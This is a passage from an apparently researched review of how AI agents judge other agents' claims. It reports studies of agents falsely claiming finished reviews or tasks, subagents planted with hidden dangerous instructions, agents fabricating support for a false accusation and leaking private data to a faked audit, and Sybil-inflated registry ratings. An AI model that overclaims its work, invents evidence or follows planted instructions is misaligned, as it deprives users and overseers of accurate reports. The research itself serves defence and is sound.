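In OverclaimBench, agents explicitly claimed that their review was complete in 409 of the 774 incomplete runs, or 52.8%. Smyth and colleagues didn't report how often agents made the same claim after a complete review, but that rate can't exceed 100%. The claim's likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1/0.528, which means agents were at most about 1.9 times as likely to make the claim after a complete review as after an incomplete one.

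If A thought a review was equally likely to be complete or incomplete, the agent's claim of full coverage would raise the probability that it was complete to at most 65%. In the benchmark, only 366 runs covered every file. Even if the agent claimed full coverage in all of them, only 366 of 775 such claims, or 47%, would have been true.

The limit varies widely between models. By the same calculation, it is about 1.4 for Qwen3.8-27B and 10 for Grok-4.6. The figure for Grok rests on only eight false claims, so the true limit could plausibly be from about 5 to 20. How a provider runs a model may matter too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the planted defects when one provider ran it and 42% when another did.

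The ratio may also differ a lot on other tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler ones, so an agent's claim to have read three short files may be much stronger evidence that it read them. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. And if agents report more carefully when they suspect they are being tested, the ratio will be lower in ordinary use.

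A newer or more capable model isn't necessarily more honest. The GPT-5.6 models' rate of 93.6% came after OpenAI had trained o3 to admit failure. Smyth and colleagues found that, within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as less capable ones to mislead about an incomplete review.

A can estimate the likelihood ratio for its own tasks by comparing a sample of B's reports with the logs. A small sample can show that a claim is weak evidence. If B claims full coverage in 30 of 60 incomplete reviews, its false-claim rate is probably between 38% and 62%, so the ratio is unlikely to be much above 2.6. Showing that the ratio is above 11, as the migration requires, would again take about 33 cases without a false claim.

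## Experiments on how agents treat one another's claims

Even if a receiver knows how often a sender's reports are false, it still has to give each report the right weight. Researchers have tested what sways language models in the receiver's position, both with a single sender and in groups that must agree on an answer.

### How a sender's label affects a receiver

An *orchestrator*, an agent that assigns work to subagents, often sees a label for each one, such as the name of the model it runs on. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether these labels influence which subagent an orchestrator relies on.

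Each task gave the orchestrator four subagents. Three worked for the user, while the fourth had hidden instructions that made its advice dangerous, for example by telling it to ignore a risk. The orchestrator couldn't change files itself, so it had to assign every change to a subagent. In some tasks the labels were true, and in others the researchers hid or swapped them. Eight models took the orchestrator's role, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. They ran in up to three software environments (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi), which produced 27,826 valid runs.

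Some labels indicated whether a subagent belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. Under OpenCode, orchestrators obtained the dangerous response in 25.9% of tasks when these labels were true and in 74.6% when the researchers reversed them. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on how often the dangerous response determined the actions that followed, which rose from 18.1% of tasks to 25.3%.

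The labels may not account for the whole difference. Each scenario had 63 tasks, which is the number of ways to combine seven labelling schemes, three kinds of hidden instruction and three rules on how many subagents to consult, so each combination can have had only one set of models. In the examples Mao and colleagues describe, the models changed along with the labels.

When another subagent contradicted the dangerous response, orchestrators still acted on that response 72.0% of the time on average, with rates from 48.0% to 100% across systems. The study lists only 760 runs in which the dangerous subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, so these percentages describe a small share of the total.

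Among tasks with at least one unsafe response, consulting all four subagents cut the share in which the orchestrator adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the risk spread further almost as often as before. The extra answers raised the share of tasks with evidence supporting the unsafe response from 39.0% to 64.5%, and the share with evidence contradicting it from 16.2% to 35.2%.

The timing of a correction mattered more. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator changed its decision before any agent had acted on it, and in 56.5% when it changed it afterwards. In the migration example, A should therefore look for objections to B's report before it copies the first record.

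Mao and colleagues also tried three defences, with MiniMax-M3 as the only orchestrator. The table shows a score for the harm left at the end of a task (higher is worse) and the average time per task.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 (153 s) | 16.7 (285 s) | 20.6 (132 s) |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 (270 s) | 14.4 (287 s) | 22.1 (160 s) |
| Prove that the labels are genuine | 24.1 (266 s) | 16.9 (269 s) | 23.4 (139 s) |
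| Require a check before any change | 17.3 (341 s) | 17.7 (370 s) | 21.6 (187 s) |

Mao and colleagues conclude that hiding the labels helps most consistently, because it improved 20 of the 24 scores. But two of the four that got worse were harm scores, so the case for hiding labels is weaker than that count suggests. A genuine label identifies the subagent, but the subagent's advice can still be unsafe. Proving the labels genuine increased the harm score in all three environments, though only slightly in OpenClaw. The researchers attribute the increase to the labels becoming more convincing.

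### Passing on a subagent's claim

An orchestrator also reports to someone, such as a user or another agent. If it repeats a subagent's claim without checking it, it adds no evidence for the claim. This may help explain why reports on incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading more often when models had to use subagents, although Smyth and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

Even a partial check can add a lot of evidence about a claim, unlike repeating the claim, which leaves the odds that it is true unchanged. Suppose a subagent skipped 20 of the 100 files in a folder but says it read them all. If the orchestrator checks the subagent's log for ten files picked at random, it will find at least one skipped file about 90% of the time. Finding all ten in the log is therefore about 10 times as likely if the subagent read every file as if it skipped 20.

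### Trust that leads an agent to reveal too much

A receiver can also make a mistake by giving a sender information that the sender doesn't need. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,488 exchanges between two agents, in which one held confidential data and the other asked for help with a task that required only part of it. For example, a project manager planning a budget needs the team's total pay but not each person's salary.

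The researchers set the data holder's trust in the other agent to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and measured how often it revealed more than the task required. The table shows the results for four models in one software framework, AgentScope.

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

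Part of this increase was built into the experiment, because the trust setting also controlled how strictly the data holder checked requests and how much detail it gave. The software framework also affected how often agents revealed too much. At the lowest trust setting, DeepSeek did so in 12% of exchanges under AgentScope and 38% under AutoGen.

Xu and colleagues call their result a paradox because they found that trust also helped agents complete their tasks. Their evidence for this benefit is doubtful, because the success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B (about 5%, 22% and 71%) are the same as its rates of revealing too much. A high success rate may therefore mean only that the agent handed over more data.

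The paper tested two defences on DeepSeek and Llama-3-8B. Splitting the confidential data among several agents reduced Llama's rate at high trust from 71% to 38%, but raised it at low trust from 5% to 15%. Adding an agent that enforced the privacy rules reduced the high-trust rate to 36% and raised the low-trust rate to 9%. Llama-3-8B is a small, old model, and the paper doesn't name the exact versions of the others, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

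The study measured disclosure rather than belief, but many requests rely on the requester's report of its own state. For example, an agent that says "I need the access code to repair this module" is making a claim about its situation and intentions. Urgent or out-of-scope requests led to excessive disclosure in 41% of cases, about twice the rate for openly malicious ones (20%), so a receiver that watches only for obvious attacks will miss the more effective kind of request.

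### Claims that cost something to check

In many settings, a receiver can check some of a sender's claims but lacks the resources to check them all. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) models this situation as a game called MixTalk. The sender might be a job applicant, an insurance claimant or a used-car seller. It knows 12 or 24 facts, half of which the receiver can check, and decides which to state and whether to state them truthfully. The receiver uses part of a limited budget for each check, then estimates all the facts. The sender gains if certain estimates are too favourable, but is heavily penalised if a check exposes a lie.

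Five models played both sender and receiver against one another, with 90 rounds for each pairing. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, tied for the best average score as a sender (0.52) but scored only 0.38 as a receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.45 as a sender and 0.55 as a receiver. GPT-4.1-mini was an exception because it was weak in both roles.

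A receiver's score was roughly its accuracy minus a deduction for the checks it made, so a low score did not mean that a model was easy to fool. In the version with 12 facts, all five models had an accuracy between 0.83 and 0.86. GPT-4.1-mini scored −0.20 because its deduction was 1.03, compared with 0.28 to 0.46 for the other models.

A receiver can calculate how much a check is worth. In the migration example, A's best choice after the unreliable sender's report was to wait and lose 10 units. If A first checks the connection list and starts only if the list is clear, its expected loss falls to about 6, so the check is worth up to 4 units. After the reliable sender's report, the same check lowers the expected loss from about 2.3 to 0.3, so it is worth only about 2.

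Mahmud and colleagues also varied what the receiver could check, using Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When the receiver couldn't check anything and the sender lost nothing by making claims, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing facts but left out more of the unfavourable ones. To counter this, a receiver can specify what a report must cover and treat a missing item as a warning. For instance, A could require B to list every process with write permission, instead of accepting a list of the processes B has stopped.

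Receivers also lose information when they are too suspicious, and the sender may gain nothing by telling the truth. GPT-5-mini rejected true claims that made up 22% of the total importance of all the facts, compared with 11% to 13% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Advice on checking claims can help receivers. The researchers told Grok, as a receiver, which claims the most successful receivers tended to check and roughly how much they spent on checks. In the version with 24 facts, Grok then spent 18.7% less on checks and scored 6.5% higher. But Grok was responding to the senders' old messages, so the senders had no chance to exploit its new habits.

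### The penalty for sounding unsure

An agent that isn't certain of a claim should say so, but this may make a true claim less likely to be believed. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of claims that differed only in how confident they sounded, for example "results suggest" versus "results prove".

| | Hedged wording | Confident wording |
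|---|---|---|
| True claims that the models rejected | 14.5% | 6.8% |
| False claims that the models accepted | 43.1% | 45.7% |

The models rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was hedged, but confident wording didn't help them recognise false claims. They accepted true hedged claims about 2.0 times as often as false hedged ones, and the ratio for confident claims was almost the same, so their acceptance of a claim was only weak evidence that it was true.

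This gives senders a reason to hide their doubts. Suppose B is 80% sure that it has stopped writing, and benefits if A believes that it has. If A responds like these models, B is more likely to be believed if it says "I have stopped" instead of "I think I have stopped". A lying sender has no reason to hedge either. If every sender learns this, A can no longer tell an 80% belief from a 99% one. An attacker could also reword a true claim as a tentative one so that agents reject it.

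The evidence for this penalty is weak. The percentages match 10 rejections out of 69 hedged claims and 5 out of 73 confident ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 account for the increase. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected hedged and confident true claims equally often, and Qwen2.5-72B rejected slightly more of the confident ones. The claims also came from search results, which a model may treat differently from another agent's report.

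All five models date from 2024. Zhan and colleagues later tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They repeated a test in which half of the search results supported a false answer, but not the experiment on wording. When the newer models reached a verdict, it was wrong 42.5% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the older models. Newer models may therefore be better at weighing conflicting claims, but they are still easy to mislead.

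A receiver can reduce the incentive to sound certain by asking for a probability and later scoring it with a rule that rewards honest estimates, like the one Hathidara used in training.

### Groups that fail to agree

Agents in a group have to combine many claims. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a seemingly very easy task. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to agree on any one of these starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another.

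In each round, every agent proposed a number and explained its choice to the others. Each agent then voted on whether to stop, and the game ended when two-thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds. The researchers counted a result as valid if all the honest agents settled on the same number and that number was one of their starting numbers.

In 600 runs with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of the groups reached a valid result. Most of the others ran out of time rather than settling on a wrong number. Larger groups succeeded less often (33.3% with 16 agents, compared with 46.6% with four).

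In groups made up entirely of honest agents running Qwen3-14B, a prompt warning that some agents might be malicious lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and doubled the time the groups took to agree.

The researchers then added between one and four malicious agents to groups of eight honest ones. Agreement became rarer, again because groups ran out of time. The voting rule partly explains this. With four malicious agents in a group of 12, all eight honest agents must vote to stop the game early unless a malicious agent votes to stop too. The malicious agents were less dangerous than those in the Byzantine generals problem, since they couldn't tell different agents different things.

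These results come from two small models. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs without faulty agents and Qwen3-8B in only 15.8%, so current leading models might do much better. But ordinary software can handle the agreement, so the models only have to decide what to report. If all the agents are honest and receive every message, a simple program can solve the task in one round by having each agent adopt the lowest starting number. If some agents may be faulty, the group can use an established protocol.

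### Groups with a malicious majority

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) were much more optimistic. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, they reported that groups of seven language-model agents could work well even if six were malicious. On arithmetic word problems, the groups' majority answers were right 70% to 90% of the time, depending on which agents could communicate. This seems to contradict the rule that a group can tolerate faults in fewer than a third of its agents.

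The "malicious" agents, however, were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the GPT-4o-mini used for the honest agent, and were not trying to deceive anyone. The researchers had picked ten questions that weak models tend to get wrong, but 63% to 71% of the whole group's answers were already right before the agents talked. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six malicious ones must have been right 57% to 67% of the time.

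The groups did worse on ten questions about whether a request was safe to answer. Their majority answers were right at least 80% of the time in three of the seven arrangements, but between 10% and 30% of the time in the other four.

Zheng and colleagues also developed a method that gives more weight to confident answers. The best version uses software that estimates from each model's internal activity whether its answer is right. When all the agents could communicate with one another, this version raised the share of agents with the right answer from 14% to 100%. The researchers had trained the software on answers labeled right or wrong. The software also needs access to every agent's internal activity, which a receiver usually lacks when another company runs the agent.

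### Why the theorem still holds

The one-third limit would apply even if the malicious agents had been skilled liars. It concerns loyal agents that have to agree on a value they can learn only from messages. In the arithmetic test, every agent had the question and could work out the answer.

In the proof for three agents, A can't tell whether B or C is faulty because it has only their messages. If the disputed message is "17 × 24 = 408", A can do the multiplication and doesn't need to know who is faulty. If all the honest agents can do this reliably, they will agree on 408 without communicating, however many others lie.

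The theorem also requires little of a group in which six out of seven agents are faulty, because the one loyal agent has no other loyal agent to agree with. The theorem doesn't address whether that agent's answer is correct. Finally, the theorem is about what a protocol can guarantee against every possible attack, so a high average score on ten questions doesn't contradict it.

A self-report such as "I have stopped writing" is more like the commander's order in the generals problem than like a sum, because B may know whether it has stopped but A can't work it out by reasoning. The task set by Berdoz and colleagues also involves private values, but no starting number in it is more correct than another. B's report is either true or false, so the agents could agree on it and still be wrong.

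If A can see the database's connection list, its position is more like that of an agent that can check a sum.

### Judging answers instead of confidence

When agents can check an answer, they can use better methods than a simple vote. In Lee and colleagues' method, each agent scores the others' answers, discards some of those it scores lower than its own, and revises its answer using the rest.

The researchers tested this on difficult competition problems with four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol and three malicious agents. The malicious agents gave wrong answers and claimed to be completely confident. After six rounds, a majority of the honest agents had the right answer to 93.3% of the problems, compared with 10.0% under the version of Zheng and colleagues' method that relies on agents' stated confidence. Three malicious agents out of seven exceeds the one-third limit, but again the honest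 agents could solve the problems themselves.

The honest agents had answered every problem correctly before the discussion started, so talking to the others made them slightly worse. Discussion was more useful for weak agents. On another set of mathematics problems, a small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 60% in one type of network. Discussion also requires more computation, since seven agents need 91 model calls for six rounds, compared with seven calls if each simply answers the question.

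Jo and Park separate the agents that write answers from those that score them. Their system combines the scores using a *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance from all the scores. For a single score per answer, this is the ordinary median. Suppose that five agents score two answers out of 20, and two of the five are colluding to promote the worse one:

| | Scores | Average | Median |
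|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer | 14, 15, 16, 0, 0 | 9 | 14 |
| Worse answer | 4, 5, 6, 20, 20 | 11 | 6 |

The worse answer has the higher average score, but the better one has the higher median. The method requires a majority of scorers to be honest and to judge soundly.

Scoring other agents' claims helps little if the scorers can't test them. An agent that reads "I have stopped writing" can score how plausible the sentence sounds, but a false report may sound as plausible as a true one. Lee and colleagues restricted their method to tasks with answers that agents can check objectively. Even on those tasks, an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them.

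### Adjusting trust during a conversation

Making agents more suspicious protects them from some false claims but also makes them less useful. In a preliminary test by Zhan and colleagues, telling agents to scrutinise their search results reduced the success rate of false information from 41% to 14%, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks they completed from 83% to 54%. In the number game, the warning about malicious agents made agreement less likely even when no malicious agents were present.

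A more selective approach is to lower trust only in particular agents. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) studies this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists use to describe how people influence one another's opinions. The study found that the model closely matched the behaviour of groups of language-model agents. In a simple form, each agent updates its opinion as follows:

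new opinion = *s* × own initial opinion + (1 − *s*) × weighted average of the others' opinions

Here *s* is the agent's stubbornness, and the weights are how much it trusts each of the others. Suppose three honest agents have seen evidence that B is still writing, so they start with a probability of 0 that it has stopped. A fourth agent always says 1. If the honest agents trust everyone equally and have a stubbornness of 0.1, their opinions will settle at 0.75, so all three will wrongly believe that B has probably stopped.

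Raising the honest agents' stubbornness to 0.5 lowers the final value to 0.25, but it also keeps honest agents further apart from one another. Two honest agents that start at 0 and 1 and listen only to each other end up about 0.05 apart with a stubbornness of 0.1, and 0.33 apart with a stubbornness of 0.5.

The study therefore proposes adjusting trust during the conversation. In the example with four agents, if the honest agents keep their stubbornness at 0.1 but reduce the weight they give the fourth agent from a third to 1%, their opinions settle at about 0.08. The honest agents also remain open to one another. In the study's experiments, this kind of defence limited the attacker's influence while the group continued to cooperate.

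When agents can check answers, they can spot those that keep giving wrong ones. Deciding whom to distrust is harder when the claim is about an agent's private state, since an agent that disagrees with the rest may be the only one that knows the truth. If B knows that it is still writing, it should keep saying so even if every other agent believes it has stopped. A rule that lowers trust in any agent that refuses to change its mind would then lead the others to ignore the only one with the right information.

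## What has been observed among deployed AI agents

In those experiments, researchers chose the tasks and often supplied the false claims. Deployed agents leave other evidence, such as public ratings, records of their conversations with users, and accounts of failures. This evidence seldom shows how often reports are false, but it comes from conditions closer to those a receiver will face.

### A public registry of agents

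If neither A nor anyone it trusts has dealt with B, A could look B up in a registry that follows ERC-8004, a standard for listing and rating AI agents on a blockchain (a public record that many computers maintain jointly). The standard came into use on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later.

It defines three registries. The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and links it to a file in which the owner describes the agent and lists its services. In the *reputation registry*, reviewers give agents numerical ratings and can add tags to show what a rating measures. The *validation registry* is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the job and loses a deposit if their verdict is wrong.

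For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry running on any of the three chains.

The identity registries listed 173,473 agents, but most entries were placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. The same one-sentence description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 entries. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchains by October 2026, but such totals are a poor measure of how many agents work.

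### What the designers claim

An early draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard says the standard makes feedback public and puts it in a common format. It warns that one party can still inflate an agent's rating by using many identities (a Sybil attack). Its designers expect others to build systems that decide which reviewers to trust, and they acknowledge that the registry can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

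The draft proposes stronger evidence for tasks with higher stakes, on a scale from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis. Client ratings are the weakest kind of evidence, and validation is for riskier tasks. No validation registry was running by May, so a receiver had only the ratings, even when a mistake would be dangerous.

The draft also limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required a reviewer to have the rated agent's signed permission. The deployed version does neither. Any account can rate an agent unless it belongs to the agent's owner or operator, and it can enter almost any number. Xiong and colleagues found revenue entries averaging about 1,640 alongside ratings out of 5 and out of 100, so an average of all these numbers doesn't measure anything in particular. Scales could be mixed even within a single tag, such as "review" on Ethereum, where the median score was 4 but some scores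 were as high as 100.

### Reviewers with the same source of money

A blockchain account needs some cryptocurrency to pay transaction fees, so someone has to send it the first coins. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first coins to their source and flagged reviewers whose coins came from the same account, either directly or through other reviewers. They then recalculated every agent's score without the flagged reviewers.

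| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Share of ratings left after removal | 58.6% | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The flagged reviewers' behaviour also looked automated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. They gave a score of exactly 70 in 73% of their ratings.

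A shared source of money doesn't prove that reviewers were working together. Many unrelated people may get their first coins from the same cryptocurrency exchange, and Xiong and colleagues don't mention excluding exchanges' accounts, so the method may flag some honest reviewers. It can also miss coordinated ones, because it ignores money that came through a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. On Base, one operator used such a contract to fund 80 reviewers. Each reviewer gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the reviewers made no further transactions.

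Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by a median of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. On Ethereum, flagged ratings inflated scores more for agents with a valid file and a listed service, the ones a client is most likely to consider. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of these agents, and removing their ratings lowered scores by a median of 15.9 points.

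Honest reviewers would normally have dealt with the agents they rate, but the registry doesn't require evidence of this. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings included no reference to a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment used by x402, the payment protocol described earlier. Some of the others may have used free services or paid in another way.

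Citing a payment didn't make a rating more credible either, because the registry doesn't check these references. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings that cited a payment and 92.6% of those that cited nothing, so the reference doesn't help tell flagged from unflagged reviewers (its likelihood ratio is about 1).

### What one rating can change

Most agents have so few ratings that one more can change their average considerably. If an agent has two ratings that average 85, a third rating of 100 raises it to 90.

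Xiong and colleagues calculated how many top ratings an agent would need to reach an average of 90, using only tags with scores between 0 and 100. The median rated agent needed one on all three blockchains, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. The median fee for submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

These figures show how easily someone could manipulate a score, not how often anyone did. Xiong and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone lost money by trusting a manipulated score. The sums at stake were still small. Among the agents on Base whose payments the researchers could identify, the median had received 70 cents in total.

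Using the median rating instead of the average would prevent one extreme score from deciding the result, but it wouldn't help much when ratings are scarce. Agents on Ethereum had two ratings on average, so three false ones would be enough to control the median.

A could instead count only reviewers it already trusts, which the registry allows. They would play the same part as the pre-trusted members in EigenTrust. But *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis posted on an Ethereum research forum, found that agents rarely rate one another and that few reviewers and agents are connected. For most agents, A would probably find no rating from a reviewer it trusts.

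### False reports in coding sessions

The registry contains ratings of agents but not the work behind them. Records of coding sessions include much more of the work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents in 1,639 software projects. The developers had either published their chat histories with their code or agreed to public logging.

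The researchers looked for episodes of *misalignment*, defined as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects to what it did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed episodes, quoting the messages that supported them. In a second pass, the same model rejected nearly half of the proposals for weak evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

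Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes. Typically, the agent claimed success too early, for example by saying that a feature worked or an upload had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. In more than a quarter of these cases, the agent also broke an explicit instruction, as when it reported meeting a requirement even though the required file was missing.

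The 22.58% is a share of the episodes found, not of all sessions or reports. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes. Even if each came from a different session, at most 18% of the sessions would contain a false report that this method detected.

The share of misalignment episodes that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but agents did not necessarily become less honest. Misalignment of all kinds became less frequent per developer message, so the share could have risen because other problems declined faster. Command-line agents also became more common in the data, and false reports made up 26.7% of their episodes, compared with 20.4% for agents in code editors. Within each group, the rise was small enough to be due to chance.

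Agents seldom corrected themselves. Across all kinds of episodes, only 1,504 had a visible resolution. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3.0% it did so unprompted. The true proportion of self-corrections is probably higher, because an agent that corrects itself before anyone objects doesn't produce an episode.

Problems also tended to recur. The next session in the same project contained an episode 51.9% of the time after a session with at least one, and 33.6% of the time after a session with none. A receiver can therefore treat a recent failure as a warning about the next job. However, part of the difference may arise because some developers object more readily than others.

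### Invented support for a false claim

A developer can often see whether an agent's claim is true, but another agent may try to check it by asking others. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) tested what happens when agents do this, using a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person, and many had weeks of conversation history. The agents could post in a forum, send private messages, trade, and vote on one another's posts.

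In one test, researchers got an agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents invented supporting details, such as a claim that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the discussion a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes.

The agent that made the post wrote 108 of the comments itself, and the researchers had prompted a few other agents to support it, so the total doesn't show how many would have joined in on their own. Counting supporters can also mislead a receiver. If it treated 40 supporters as independent witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, it would multiply the odds that the claim was true by nearly 1,500. The right factor was close to 1, because all the comments stemmed from one false post.

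In another test, agents received requests for information about an audit that didn't exist. Many sensibly sought confirmation, but the accounts that confirmed the audit belonged to the attacker who had sent the requests. Some agents then disclosed details of their private conversations. One also reported that it had already completed the verification, but the system logs contradicted this.

Other agents refused, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research doesn't say how many complied and how many refused, so the success rate is unknown.

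The same problem could arise in the migration example. If B says that agent C can confirm that B has stopped writing, C's answer is useful only if A has its own reason to believe that C is independent of B and has checked. Looking at the database's connection list would be safer for A.

Accurate warnings can spread on such a platform too. One agent's post about protecting privacy became popular, and other agents later repeated its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. The researchers believe the post made the network more resistant. But they had no similar network without the post for comparison, so the agents might have become more cautious anyway.

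### Reports that contradicted the state of the system

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) also documented false claims of completion. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents and trying to make them fail. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had their own email accounts, files and chat channels.

In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. For example, agents said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

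In one case, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret, but the agent had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher approved a more drastic step, the agent reset its email program, reported the reset complete, and lost access to its own mail. It hadn't properly verified that the secret was gone. The report described an action the agent had taken, but a receiver that needed the secret deleted could easily have concluded that it was. A should similarly ask whether B's report describes a step B took or the result A needs, because the writing may continue after B reports "I sent the stop command."

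Shapira and colleagues set out to find which failures were possible, not to estimate how common they were. They also gave the agents unusually broad permissions and did not follow the security advice for the software they used. A single contradicted report is enough to show that such failures occur, but A can't use eleven selected case studies to estimate how often to expect one.

Model providers can search far more records than outside researchers can. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among problems seen in coding work, and that Anthropic acknowledges Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. But providers decide which findings to publish, so the number of disclosures partly reflects how open each company is. A company that discloses no problems may have more reliable agents, or it may have looked less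 carefully.

### Why the laboratory rates look higher

In OverclaimBench, the test in which agents reviewed large collections of files, 622 of the 1,140 final reports (54.6%) were misleading about how much the agent had read. That is three times the 18% upper limit for the sessions Tang and colleagues studied. The tasks explain part of the gap, since Smyth and colleagues chose large reviews that brought out overclaiming.

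Another reason is that a false report enters Tang and colleagues' data only if the developer notices it and says so in the chat. A developer will probably find out within minutes if an agent wrongly says that a website is online, but nothing visible goes wrong if it wrongly says that it has read 240 proofs. Suppose agents make 100 false claims of each kind, and developers object to 80 of the claims about websites and 5 of the claims about proofs. False claims about websites will then appear 16 times as common in the data, although the two kinds are equally common. Such data are least informative about claims that are hard to check, and those are the claims for which a receiver most needs to know how often agents are wrong.

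Comparing reports with work records avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37.2% of real coding reports, including reports to which no developer objected. That also suggests that developers miss many false reports. But the studies' figures can't show what fraction developers notice, because the studies used different sessions and different definitions of a false report, and one counted sessions while the other counted reports.

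The people who supplied the session logs may not be typical either. They were willing to publish their work, and Tang and colleagues suspect most were early adopters. Private projects inside companies are largely missing. The ERC-8004 data don't have this gap, because every rating on a blockchain is public, but they don't show whether the rated agent did its work.

Causes are also hard to identify from observation alone. Command-line agents had a larger share of false reports than agents in code editors, but the two groups were often different agents doing different jobs. In an experiment, researchers can change one condition at a time, as Smyth and colleagues did when they required or prohibited subagents.

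A can't get the likelihood ratio it needs from the session logs or the case studies. Tang and colleagues counted only false reports that led to an objection, not correct reports or sessions in which an agent failed and admitted it.

An operator can collect better data by checking a random sample of past reports against the logs, rather than only those that drew complaints. Suppose A investigates B's "stopped" messages only when records go missing, which happens after one false message in five. If A has found two false messages, B has probably sent about ten.

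## Tests of protocols that attach evidence to a claim

A log of an agent's work can expose a false report, but a receiver in another organisation usually can't see the log. Some new protocols let the sender attach the relevant records to its message in a form the receiver can check. They follow the principle that a claim should rest on a record made by someone other than the claimant. Cars already apply this principle when they report another car's misbehaviour, by enclosing messages that the accused car signed.

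### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

Proof-Carrying Messages (*PCM*; Ghosh, October 2026) is one such protocol. It is built around a *signer*, a separate program that holds all the signing keys and logs what the agent does. The agent can't read the keys or write to the log.

Many tools for supervising agents lack this separation. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit shares a process with the agents it governs. Malicious code in that process could interfere with the supervisor as well as the agent.

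The PCM log is append-only, which means that the signer adds records but never changes or deletes them. To make tampering detectable, the signer uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code. Even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. If a log has four records with the codes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the signer combines them in pairs:

root = H(H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄))

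It then signs the root. To show that the third record is in the log, agent B sends the record together with *h*₄ and H(*h*₁, *h*₂). Agent A hashes the record, combines the codes in the same way and compares the result with the signed root. If B has altered the record, the two won't match. Doubling the number of records adds only one code to this *inclusion proof*, so a log with a million records needs only 20 codes.

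### From a test run to a verdict

Suppose B has changed a program that issues refunds and wants to tell A that the tests passed. Under PCM, this takes five steps:

1. B asks to run the test command. The signer records the request and its decision to allow it.
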